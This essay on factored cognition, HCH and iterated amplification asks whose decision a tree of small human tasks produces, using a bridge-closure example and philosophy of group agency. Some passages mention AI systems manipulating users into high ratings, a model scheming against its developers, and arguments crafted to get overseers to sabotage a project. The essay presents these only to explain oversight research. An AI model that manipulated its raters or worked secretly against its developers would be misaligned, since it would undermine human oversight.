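# Whose decision is the answer produced by a tree of small human tasks?

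## How a tree of small tasks produces one answer

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a question that is too big for one person. Someone splits the question into subquestions, which other people or AI models answer or split again. They pass their answers back up the tree until whoever is at the top can combine them into a single answer. AI safety researchers have worked on such schemes since the mid-2010s, mainly so that people could oversee AI systems whose work they could not check directly. Common names in this literature are factored cognition, iterated amplification and HCH.

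Each small task in the tree is a node, and the person or model at a node sees only that task. Nobody has to understand the whole question, or even know what it was. This makes the method attractive, but it also makes the answer hard to attribute. The answer might count as the judgment of one person, a group, whoever designed the tree, a trained model, or nobody.

### Why anyone would split a question

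The original motive was to train AI systems, which requires a signal that separates good output from bad. A program can supply that signal for the game of Go, because checking who won is easy, and a person can supply it for labelling pictures. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that fit neither case, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do them nor take in enough of them to judge another's attempt. Waiting for results is slow, since an economic policy may take years to show its effects. Using an easier measure instead is risky. If developers train a system to raise the satisfaction that users report, because benefit to society is much harder to measure, the system may learn to manipulate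 users into giving high ratings.

Splitting a task can help even when the pieces are hard to judge. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than the main task. The paper's example is the question of whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. One subtask is deciding how much weight a particular experiment deserves, and experts may well disagree about that. So even a good split can leave contested judgment calls at the bottom of the tree.

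It is unclear how many questions meet this condition. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts the recursive summarising of books as an early success. In that method, summaries of passages feed into summaries of longer stretches. But the paper describes empirical tests of oversight schemes in general as limited. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that which tasks split usefully is still an open problem, and warns that a subtask can be under-specified or lose needed context. For tasks that do not split well, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes keeping the task whole and asking specialists only for what their own field lets them say, for instance that a certain answer is wrong. It shares Christiano's premise that no single expert could verify superhuman work from end to end.

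### Hugh and the machine

A thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research organisation Ought, illustrates what splitting a question into tasks might achieve. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can look things up, do sums and answer many questions, though probably not one about a branch of physics that is new to them. In the thought experiment, that person can also give up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as capable and motivated as the original and also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that its reply appears at once. This arrangement, which Ought calls a one-step amplification, puts about 25 hours of thinking behind a question on which the person at the top spends fifteen minutes. If every copy gets 100 copies of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours.

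In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first put online in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this process HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive like the process. He thought it was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. HCH is closely related to what he elsewhere calls considered judgment, the answer a person would give if they could consult their own considered answers to every related question.

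Such a process may never produce an answer. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Richard Kennaway raised this worry in the comments on the post, and Vaniver replied that Hugh needs a sensible policy of answering whatever he can and splitting only what is too complicated. In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for each of them separately. The copy who receives the first lemma may ask for smaller lemmas. Eventually a copy receives a statement short enough to prove outright, and the proofs start to come back up. Christiano conceded in the comments that if the chain of questions never ends this way, his definition does not single out one answer.

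A working scheme needs a firmer rule for stopping. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives each node a budget. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget it may use, and the amount it uses is subtracted from the worker's budget.

Another commenter on the post, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, which human is used and how long each copy has to think. Somebody has to choose these settings, and a tree of cautious Hughs with an hour each may well give a different answer from a tree of impatient Hughs with a minute each.

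People can only guess how much such a tree could achieve. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thinking each. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would involve about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years, though no participant would work for more than a day. cousin_it was not convinced, objecting that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

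### Weak and strong HCH

In the form described so far, a node receives a question in words and returns an answer in words. This is weak HCH, which Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, pictures as an infinite tree of humans in boxes. Its weakness is limited bandwidth, since every message between two nodes has to be short enough for a person to read in the time allowed. A worker could not sort a list of a million items, for example, because the list would be too long to send.

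Strong HCH loosens this in two ways, which Ought explains with small examples. The first is the pointer, a label that stands for some data without displaying it. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unopened inside a subquestion. This makes it manageable to summarise a whole book, since the worker can read a few sentences and send pointers to the rest down the tree. The second is the follow-up message, which lets a worker ask a further question of a node that has already replied, or give a third node a pointer to the one that replied. In Zhu's slightly different description, the people in boxes talk to each other directly and share an external memory that all of them can read and write. Zhu also notes that Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong form while most readers took it to mean the weak one, so the term can mislead when used alone.

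Unlike copies of Hugh, real workers can't be frozen while their subquestions are being answered. Ought's preferred solution is to assign several workers to one node. The first works until they ask a subquestion, and another takes over when the reply arrives, relying on the notes left in the workspace. So even "the person at the top" could be several strangers working in turn from shared notes.

Some recent systems built from language models have much the same structure. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment, where a model can use code to work on it and send subqueries to other model calls. This is close to handling the input by pointer. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), each subtask starts in a fresh context and returns only its result. The paper proves that a recursive model with local space S can solve problems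 that need a number of steps exponential in S, while an ordinary model would need a context of exponential length. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the scratch work behind a subanswer stays in the complete record of the run but never enters the context of the model call that requested the subanswer. A full record of the reasoning can therefore exist without any one node having read all of it.

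### An ideal, a hypothesis and a training method

Nobody can build an endless tree of copies of one person, so HCH serves as an ideal that real systems might approximate.

Factored cognition is the idea that people or machines can do complex thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought describes the contributors as agents "who don't know the big picture". *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* informally states the accompanying hypothesis that every question splits into easier ones whose answers settle it, and that the splitting can continue down to questions a smart person could answer in fifteen minutes. The hypothesis could fail because a question has no such split, or because the person in charge is not clever enough to find one. Part of the appeal of factored cognition is that people can supervise the reasoning steps, provided the steps are explicit. Ought's tutorial,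 also called *Factored Cognition*, contrasts this with supervising only the final results.

Iterated amplification is a training method that alternates between two operations, amplification and distillation. Amplification makes a person more capable by letting them put subquestions to many copies of an assistant. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a human H working with several copies of a model X. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these rounds H composes an answer to the original question. Distillation then trains X to give that answer directly, and the improved X becomes the assistant in the next iteration.

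The *Guide* illustrates this with a person called Hannah. A first model learns to answer as Hannah does alone. A second learns to answer as Hannah does when she can consult the first, and a third as she does when she can consult the second. If every imitation were perfect, the third model would answer as a tree of Hannahs three levels deep would, and each further round would add a level. HCH is the limit this procedure is meant to approach.

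The models imitate the tree imperfectly, and some of the gap is unavoidable in principle. An HCH tree could play flawless chess by searching every possible line of play, as the *Guide* observes, but a model trained to answer quickly could not. The finished model also need not work the way the tree did. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training and expect the model to learn its own way of producing the answers.

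### The old bridge

A town council asks, "Should we close the old bridge?" The question goes to the top-level overseer, who asks the first subquestions and gives the final answer. The overseer asks one worker, "Is the old bridge unsafe?" and another, "Do ambulances have a route that avoids the old bridge?" Each message has to name the bridge because the worker sees nothing else. The overseer will recommend closing it only if both answers are yes. The first worker reads the latest inspection report and replies yes. The second studies a road map and also replies yes. The overseer tells the council to close the bridge, and that reply is the assembled answer.

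| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | The question about safety, the inspection report | The proposal to close the bridge, the ambulance question, worker B's reply |
| Worker B | The question about ambulances, the road map | The proposal to close the bridge, the inspection report, worker A's reply |
| Top-level overseer | The council's question, two replies of "yes" | The report, the map, how either worker reached a reply |
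| Council | Its own question, the assembled answer | The subquestions, the replies, the rule that combined them |

Even this small tree leaves important judgments to people who lack the context. Worker A has to decide what "unsafe" means, since a bridge too weak for a lorry may be safe for someone on foot. Worker B has to decide whether a twenty-five-minute detour counts as another route. Neither knows that the town will close a bridge if the answer is "yes". Ought's taxonomy discusses a partial remedy, a command that turns the whole tree into an object that workers can inspect through pointers. But it says that inspecting a large tree in small pieces is likely to be hard for the same reasons the original question was hard.

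Most real questions would split further than two subquestions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. They first split the question into usefulness, cost and risks. Usefulness splits into the needs of particular groups of users, the likely number of passengers, and delays. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, disruption, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. They stress that combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks the city is willing to accept. With no outside measure of a good answer, the overall goal is implicit in how the human combines the parts.

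The bridge tree's rule contains a value judgment of this kind. "Only if both answers are yes" means that an unsafe bridge stays open whenever ambulances depend on it. Someone might defend or reject that choice, but neither worker had any say in it.

Several parties could own the answer. The council asked for it, the overseer chose the subquestions and announced the result, and the workers supplied the replies. The designer decided how questions are split, what information and instructions each node gets, and how answers are combined. In the bridge tree, the designer has at least decided that each worker gets one question and replies with one word. The designer might also have written the both-yes rule into the overseer's instructions, in which case the overseer only applies it. Distillation adds a last candidate, a model trained on the results of many such trees. The council could then put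 its question to the model, which would output "close it" even though no worker had looked at this bridge.

### Four senses of "whose decision"

If a single engineer had read the report and the map, weighed them, and signed the closure notice, the meaning of "the engineer's decision" would be clear. A tree of small tasks separates at least four things that the phrase normally covers together.

Origin concerns who made the judgments that went into the answer. Worker A judged that the bridge is unsafe, and worker B judged that ambulances can go another way. The overseer or the designer judged that these two considerations matter and that closure needs both, and the council made none of these judgments.

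Control concerns whose different choice would have changed the answer. For the workers this depends on what the other one said.

| A: unsafe? | B: another route? | Assembled answer | Worker who could have changed it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Close | Either |
| Yes | No | Keep open | B |
| No | Yes | Keep open | A |
| No | No | Keep open | Neither |

The person who writes the rule also has control over the answer. If that person replaced the both-yes rule with one that closes any unsafe bridge, the answer would change in only one of the four cases, the one where the bridge is unsafe and ambulances have no other route.

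Someone adopts the answer by knowingly taking it as their own. The council does so if it votes for closure and puts its name on the notice. Worker A could stand by the finding that the bridge is unsafe, but cannot adopt the decision to close it until they learn that there was one. The overseer may or may not adopt the answer, since they might tell the council "I recommend closure" or might say only that the process returned that answer.

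Answerability concerns who can be asked for reasons. A shopkeeper who loses customers because of the closure will probably ask the council first, but the council can say little more than that it followed the advice it received. The overseer can report that both replies were yes, and can defend the rule if it was the overseer's own. Only worker A can say which passage in the inspection report was decisive. A stored record might let someone reconstruct the whole chain of reasons afterwards, though no participant ever held them all at once. If a distilled model had given the answer directly, there would be no worker to question about this bridge.

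If the example is changed slightly, the four senses apply to different people. Worker A replies yes, worker B replies no, and the both-yes rule comes from the designer's instructions. The overseer applies the rule and reports that the bridge should stay open. The council accepts this, publishes it as policy, and sends the overseer to explain it at a public meeting. The two workers supplied the facts behind the policy. Worker B could have changed the outcome with a different reply, and the designer could have changed it with a different rule, but no reply from worker A would have changed it. The council adopted the policy without seeing the word "unsafe", and the overseer, who has to give reasons for it at the meeting, chose neither the facts nor the rule.

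## The view that the answer is one person's own considered judgment

The bridge decision is hard to attribute partly because different people made the judgments behind it. If the overseer, worker A and worker B were all copies of one engineer, the same person would have read the inspection report, studied the map and combined the two findings, and it would seem natural to call the result that engineer's decision. Christiano turned this idea into a definition in his early writing on HCH. He wanted a function that would return the right answer to any question, so that a machine could query it with "What should the machine do?" and act on the answer.

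### The equation J = R[J]

Hugh again has a few days to answer a question Q. He can write programs, run experiments and consult friends. He can also call J, a black box that accepts any question and immediately returns an answer. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte. Christiano writes R[Q, J] for Hugh's final answer. Since Hugh could do the same for any question, R[J] is also a question-answering function. It should be at least as good as J, because Hugh can always repeat J's answer if he has nothing to add.

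J reflects Hugh's considered judgment when

$$J = R[J].$$

When Hugh can consult J, he gives the same answers as J alone. Further reflection changes nothing, which Christiano describes as a reflective equilibrium.

It is not obvious that any such J exists. Suppose Hugh answers a certain yes-or-no question by asking J the same question and writing down the opposite. Hugh's answer then always differs from J's, so no definite answer satisfies the equation. A random answer can satisfy it, because if J returns yes with probability p, Hugh writes yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal when p is one half.

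Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to all questions at once. A randomised J assigns a probability to each possible answer to each possible question. Only finitely many files fit within a gigabyte, so J is a finite list of numbers. The set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that a mixture of any two lists is also in the set. R maps each list to another continuously, because a slight change in J's probabilities can only slightly change the probabilities of Hugh's final answer. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so there is at least one J for which J = R[J].

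The theorem allows more than one fixed point. The number depends on what Hugh does with J's replies, as a single yes-or-no question shows.

| What Hugh does | Chance he writes "yes" | Values of p that satisfy J = R[J] |
|---|---|---|
| Works out for himself that the answer is yes | 1 | 1 |
| Asks J the same question and reverses the reply | 1 − p | 1/2 |
| Asks J the same question and repeats the reply | p | Every value from 0 to 1 |
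| Asks J three times and goes with the majority | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 1/2 and 1 |

Taking a majority looks like a safeguard, but if J is always wrong then so is Hugh.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves a similar result for machines that ask questions about machines like themselves. It shows that a randomised oracle can answer such questions without contradiction. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which *Bounded Oracle Induction* notes is a generalisation of Brouwer's. The proof also establishes the stronger result that one can fix the oracle's answers to some queries arbitrarily and still find self-consistent answers to all the others. By analogy, the consistency of Hugh's answers to one set of questions is no evidence that his other answers are any good.

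The equation works especially well in Christiano's chess example, where Hugh has to say whether white wins from a given position. If it is white's turn, he lists the legal moves, asks J whether white wins from each resulting position, and answers yes if any of J's answers is yes. If it is black's turn, he does the same but answers yes only if all of J's answers are yes. If the game is over, he reads off the result himself. Any J that satisfies the equation must therefore be right about finished games, then about positions one move from the end, then two moves, and so on back to the opening. Hugh's considered judgment about chess is therefore perfect, even if he is a weak player who never looks more than one move ahead.

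Christiano noticed a problem when chess positions repeat. If position A leads only to B, and B leads only back to A, then "white wins" is a consistent answer for both positions, and so is "white does not win". To avoid this, Hugh has to phrase his questions so that each is smaller than the one before, for instance by including the number of moves left before he declares a draw.

Most questions are messier than chess, but Christiano thought Hugh could do a lot in the same way. Hugh could find the best design by comparing every candidate with every other. He could follow a long computation by advancing it one step and asking J for the result from there. He could also ask J how to approach the question. Reflection does not supply missing facts, though, so Hugh's considered judgment about the exact weight of Mars might be that somebody should measure it.

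### If every node is the same person

People usually attribute a long deliberation to one person. When Hugh works on a problem on Monday and continues from his notes on Tuesday, nobody thinks that Tuesday's reasoning belongs to someone else, even though he may have forgotten most of Monday's steps and may be taking his own notes on trust. A tree of Hughs replaces days in sequence with days in parallel, but each is still a day of Hugh's thinking, with his knowledge and his values. Defenders of HCH sometimes illustrate this with house-hunting. With unlimited time, a buyer would visit every neighbourhood in every city and assess each for safety, price and so on. If copies of the buyer made the same visits at once and reported their verdicts to the original, who then chose, it would be odd to say that somebody else had chosen the house.

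Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, gives a more formal argument that supports the same view. It starts with an assistant that does nothing, written ∅. A person H working with this assistant produces a better policy, ∅⁺, which depends on H alone. Amplifying again produces ∅⁺⁺, which uses both H and ∅⁺. But ∅⁺ itself consists of calls to H, so ∅⁺⁺ reduces to a simple computation that calls only H. The same holds after any number of rounds, and under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. Apart from the procedure that connects the calls, everything in the answer comes from how one person responds to questions, and it is hard to think of a stronger claim to an answer based on its origin.

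This argument depends on how one reads HCH. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi distinguishes three readings. In the first, HCH is a philosophical abstraction meant to capture what people mean by someone's enlightened judgment. In the second, it is an intermediate alignment scheme, more concrete than a definition but not yet a training method, and researchers ask how closely and efficiently a real system could approximate it. In the third, it is a model of computation, and researchers put a standard algorithm in the human's place and ask what problems the tree could solve. The claim that the answer is Hugh's own needs the first reading. Someone trying to approximate HCH has already assumed that its answers are worth having, and someone studying it as a model of computation has replaced Hugh with an algorithm. So even very good experimental results from trees of people would not settle whether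 the answers are any one person's judgment.

The abstraction is difficult to test because considered judgments do not occur in nature, so there is nothing to compare the tree's output with. Shimi suggests checking it against intuitions instead. Intuitively, an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and should change only when new information arrives. A fixed point meets the second condition by definition. HCH may do worse on another intuition, that a judgment about a question should answer that question. Joe Collman has argued that in a debate between AI systems, a judge who wants to do good will reward the most valuable information, whether or not anyone asked for it. Shimi applies this to HCH, where an altruistic Hugh who is asked about a bridge might reply with a treatment for cancer instead of his judgment about the bridge.

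A more basic difficulty is that nobody in the tree thinks for long. Critics have compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone works briefly and hands the result to someone else. After a year of study, Hugh would have learned new subjects and changed some of his habits, but every copy in the tree starts as the same Hugh and stops after its allotted time. *Capability amplification* gives an example in which H is a person who has one day and has never encountered calculus, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. There may be nothing H could read in a day that would make H understand the theory. The copies would have to write correct sentences about relativity without any one of them understanding it, and the understanding would somehow be spread across many of them. Christiano says that this sounds like a hard problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that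 such short-lived copies could add up to a capable thinker at all. Even if they could, they would differ from one person working on Monday and again on Tuesday, because a person who writes a textbook over several years understands it by the end.

The follow-up messages in strong HCH partly restore memory, giving a line of copies something like a continuing train of thought. In the version that Ought describes, a copy's earlier states stay available alongside its latest one, so Hugh could send one follow-up to the copy as it was before it read a certain argument and another to the copy as it was afterwards. But this also produces several versions of the same copy with different memories, which doesn't happen to an ordinary person thinking over a question.

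HCH also includes no account of why more reflection should make Hugh's answers better. Logical induction, a formal theory of how a reasoner should revise beliefs while thinking for longer, includes one. Its theorems show that such a reasoner gives more weight to its future opinions than to its current ones. No comparable theorem covers a tree of Hughs, which consists of many copies of Hugh as he is at one moment, all using the same question-answering strategy and never improving it.

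Researchers who want HCH for safety purposes can accept this. They only need a large enough team of copies of a non-expert to be potentially as capable as an expert, and several of them describe "a human thinking for a long time" as a loose picture of how that might happen. The view that the answer is Hugh's own judgment needs more than a loose picture, because it relies on the resemblance to a single person thinking.

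### Self-consistent answers that Hugh would reject

When the chain of questions need not end, J = R[J] can have many solutions. In the comments on Christiano's original post, cousin_it asked whether some of them might be strange. For example, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated. Christiano replied that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding" the right one.

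Christiano had described such a case himself. Let V be an answer that causes Hugh to write down V, whatever question he is working on. If J always returns V, then so does Hugh, and the equation holds. Christiano thought anything this extreme was unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions without consulting J, and it is not clear that any text could make him copy it regardless of the question. He was more worried about milder cases, in which a bad answer spreads through a network of related questions without copying itself perfectly. These cases become more plausible when Hugh searches through huge numbers of possible answers, because he may find one that is persuasive but not true.

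Extra copies do not help if they all fail in the same way. In a later post, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano separates random lapses from attacks. A group of copies can outvote one that goes wrong on one day in a million, but a clever argument that would persuade Hugh to sabotage the project would also persuade every copy that saw it. Christiano's proposed defence is to keep splitting questions until the pieces are too simple to carry such an argument. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated queries would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰.

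These cases matter for ownership as well as safety. Further reflection may change nothing for a brainwashed person, just as for a wise one, so a judgment needs more than stability to count as considered. And if several functions satisfy the equation, "Hugh's considered judgment" does not pick out one answer. The choice among those functions then depends on something Hugh did not supply, such as a training procedure or a rule that someone wrote.

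The best reply is to allow only questions that lead to smaller ones and eventually stop, as in the chess example with a limit on moves. Hugh's own behaviour then determines every answer. Christiano mentions this restriction as the fallback if careful scrutiny doesn't catch the bad cases. It sacrifices some of the generality that made the equation attractive, but it makes the view much stronger.

### Whether Hugh is good enough

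Even a unique answer might be a poor one. Christiano raised this objection himself, using the example of a four-year-old whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. An adult with a few seconds per question might do no better. Perhaps a wiser being would see a tree of adults the same way, as a fine process carried out by people who weren't clever enough for it.

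Christiano answers that reasoning may have a threshold. An adult with a few days knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the reply, while a four-year-old doesn't. Adding copies of a reasoner below the threshold helps little, but a large enough tree of copies above it could carry out any reasoning that works, a property he calls universality. Chess is a supporting example, since a tree built from copies of a four-year-old would play terribly and one built from copies of an ordinary adult would probably play perfectly. He offers no proof for questions without clear rules.

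*Towards formalizing universality* attempts a definition. Let 𝔼 stand for an observer's expectations, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for two other sets of beliefs. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², from the observer's point of view, if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)]$$

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Roughly, whatever the observer learns about where the two disagree, the observer continues to trust 𝔼¹. A question-answering system is universal if, given resources that grow with the complexity of its rival, it dominates whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to any other computation. As *Towards formalizing universality* acknowledges, the result depends on who is observing. A process that relies on Alice's judgment cannot be universal from Christiano's point of view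 unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows.

The four-year-old's tree gives bad answers, but they are still the child's own, so the example does less damage to this view than it seems to. The defence against attacks is a bigger problem, because it lets each copy see only very simple questions, and people cannot use many of their skills under that restriction. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of translating a French sentence without letting any translator see the whole of it. Quality falls, and after enough rounds the overseer may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thinks that enough copies of this overseer might still be universal. But the real Hugh knows things that the impoverished one has lost, so by the formal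 definition the restricted tree is not universal from Hugh's own point of view. Making the tree safer therefore gives Hugh less reason to regard it as himself thinking for longer.

### Which human the tree contains

Any system someone could build would use predictions of a person instead of copies. In the original HCH post, Christiano defines a realisable version for a prediction algorithm P as P's prediction of what "a human" would say after consulting the same system. He warns that this is quite different from P's prediction of ideal HCH, because prediction errors enter at every level.

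This view depends on the model learning from one person's examples. One person can supply only so many, so a developer training a large model will probably collect examples from many people. The model would then learn a blend of their habits. A tree built from it might combine one contributor's caution with another's knowledge of bridges, and no contributor could claim the answer as their own by saying "every node is me".

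This obstacle is practical, not one of principle. In Christiano's early proposal, the system consults a single person, Hugh, on about 1% of questions and predicts his answers to the rest. A good enough predictor might need no more than that. But Christiano wrote in the same post that it was unclear whether such a system would continue to reflect the human's judgment, and he saw a conflict between that goal and capability. If Hugh is guarded and refuses to engage with strange arguments, the system stays closer to his interests but is less capable. For Christiano, "the question" was whether a prudent person could achieve both.

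### What Hugh would conclude and what Hugh has decided

Even if the tree is faithful to Hugh, its answer is unique, and Hugh is wise enough, one can still object that Hugh has not actually drawn the conclusion. He would have drawn it under conditions that nobody can bring about.

Philosophers know this problem from theories that define a person's good as what an ideal adviser would recommend. In Peter Railton's influential version, what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. A review by Norlin (1995) describes two of Connie Rosati's objections to such theories. The first is that a person may not care what the adviser wants. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt one's friends, but someone without empathy may be unmoved by an empathetic adviser's wishes. Rosati also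 doubted that the adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity takes two different sorts of person, and anyone who could appreciate both might lack the settled character needed to prefer either.

HCH avoids some of this. The copies start with Hugh's own concerns, and no single copy has to appreciate both lives, since one could imagine the first and another the second. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments do not affect theories that require only what a person is capable of knowing, and HCH is close to that. But the copy at the top then has to choose between two written reports. David Sobel, another critic of these theories, argued in 1994 that a description cannot convey what a life is like to someone who has not lived it. If he is right, dividing the task among copies moves the difficulty to the top copy, which has to compare the reports.

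Another question is which version of Hugh the tree should copy. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's complaint that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, although a person may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that the ideals should be counted among the motives. This reply would partly work for HCH too. If Hugh is trying to become more patient, every copy shares that ambition, but every copy also has his current impatience and no time to outgrow it.

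The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), made the best-known argument against treating "would have agreed" as agreement. He was responding to John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, "is no contract at all". In one example, two poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing, and one says that the other would surely have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. If abandoning it is fair, Dworkin argues, the reason to do it is that it is fair, and the imagined agreement adds no further reason.

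In another of his examples, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. The owner's willingness to sell on Monday is no reason to force the sale on Wednesday. This example applies less well to HCH, because the hypothetical Hugh has thought more than the real one, not less. The poker example does apply. If the tree has found good reasons to sell Hugh's house, those reasons may justify selling it, but the fact that Hugh would have concluded this is not a further reason.

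Whether the objection applies depends on the question. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls Dworkin's point the "standard indictment" and argues that it matters only where consent was relevant to begin with. The duty not to harm others, for example, doesn't require anyone's consent. Similarly, whether a lemma is true doesn't depend on Hugh's agreement, so a tree that proves it takes no decision away from him. The objection does apply to whether he should sell his house, because that is his decision.

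Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent for some purposes. He first restates the poker point in general form. If an act is permissible because someone would consent, and they would consent for certain reasons, then those reasons seem to justify the act without the consent. Enoch answers with the case of an unconscious Christian Scientist who would refuse a blood transfusion. The doctor thinks the patient's religious reasons are bad, but it still counts for the doctor that the patient is deeply committed to them and would refuse. So the hypothetical refusal can matter to other people even when the reasons behind it do not persuade them.

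Enoch then separates two things people want from autonomy: nonalienation, which is being treated in keeping with their deepest commitments, and sovereignty, which is having some decisions be theirs to make. In his example, he asks his daughter for the salt at dinner, and she withholds it out of concern for his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but how much salt he eats is up to him, even if he would choose differently under better conditions. In his view, hypothetical consent can sometimes secure nonalienation but never sovereignty.

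A faithful tree of Hughs could therefore give Hugh an answer that fits his values, perhaps better than anything he would have produced alone. If he thinks over the advice to sell and keeps the house, that is his decision, however many copies of him recommended selling. If he agrees and sells, he has adopted the tree's answer, but he did that himself after the tree had finished.

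## The view that the answer belongs to the group

When the workers in a tree are different people, none of them can claim the answer on the grounds that every node is a copy of themselves. Outsiders might still attribute the answer to the workers as a group. People say that a court found someone liable, or that a committee promoted someone, without knowing what each member thought. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such statements can be literally true. If they are right, the advice to close the old bridge could be a judgment of the overseer and the workers as a group.

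### What makes a group an agent

*Group Agency*, List and Pettit's 2011 book, sets three conditions that any agent must meet, human or not. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises them: an agent has representational states, such as beliefs; it has motivational states, such as desires or preferences; and it can process the two together to act on them. The conditions depend on what a state does, whatever it is made of, so a company's minutes and budget could serve as its beliefs and preferences if they guided what the company did in the right way.

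In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) also requires rational unity over time. Something that believes p and learns that p implies q must come to believe q or give up one of its other beliefs. If it wants a result and believes that an act will bring it about, it must tend to perform that act, other things being equal. Pettit requires this only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions.

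The opposing view is that talk of group beliefs is shorthand. Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are. A group would then never hold a belief that most of its members lack, and there would be no reason to count it as a thinker in addition to its members. To answer Quinton, List and Pettit needed an example of a group with good grounds for a judgment that most of its members reject, and they found one in legal scholarship.

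### The discursive dilemma on the old bridge

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, complained that theories of adjudication ignored the fact that appeal judges decide in groups. In an example from their later work, three judges hear a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract. One judge finds both, one finds only a contract, and one finds only a breach. Two of the three would therefore find the defendant not liable, yet a majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach. The verdict depends on whether the court counts votes on the outcome or on the separate issues. This is the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, thought judges who face it should discuss the two methods openly and take a "metavote" on which to use.

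The bridge tree can produce the same pattern if the same three workers answer both questions and the overseer takes the majority reply on each before applying the both-yes rule.

| | A: unsafe? | B: another route? | Would close the bridge under the both-yes rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Worker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

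The overseer sees two majorities for yes and recommends closure. But if the workers had seen the whole question and the rule, two of the three would have kept the bridge open. Each has a coherent reason, since worker 2 thinks that ambulances need the bridge and worker 3 thinks that it is safe. This pattern is not rare. If every worker were equally likely to reply yes or no to each question, independently of the others, it would occur in 6 of the 64 possible sets of replies, or about 9% of the time.

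Pettit gives a starker example, in which three employees who own their company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three reject the sacrifice, although each point has a two-to-one majority. If a chairperson took a show of hands on each point and derived the decision from the results, the group would decide to make a sacrifice that every member opposes.

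List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons from shared premises. Majority voting is not specially to blame. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, consider every procedure that turns members' judgments into group judgments and ask whether any of them meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
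- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

They also want the group's judgments to be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They prove that no procedure can meet all of these conditions.

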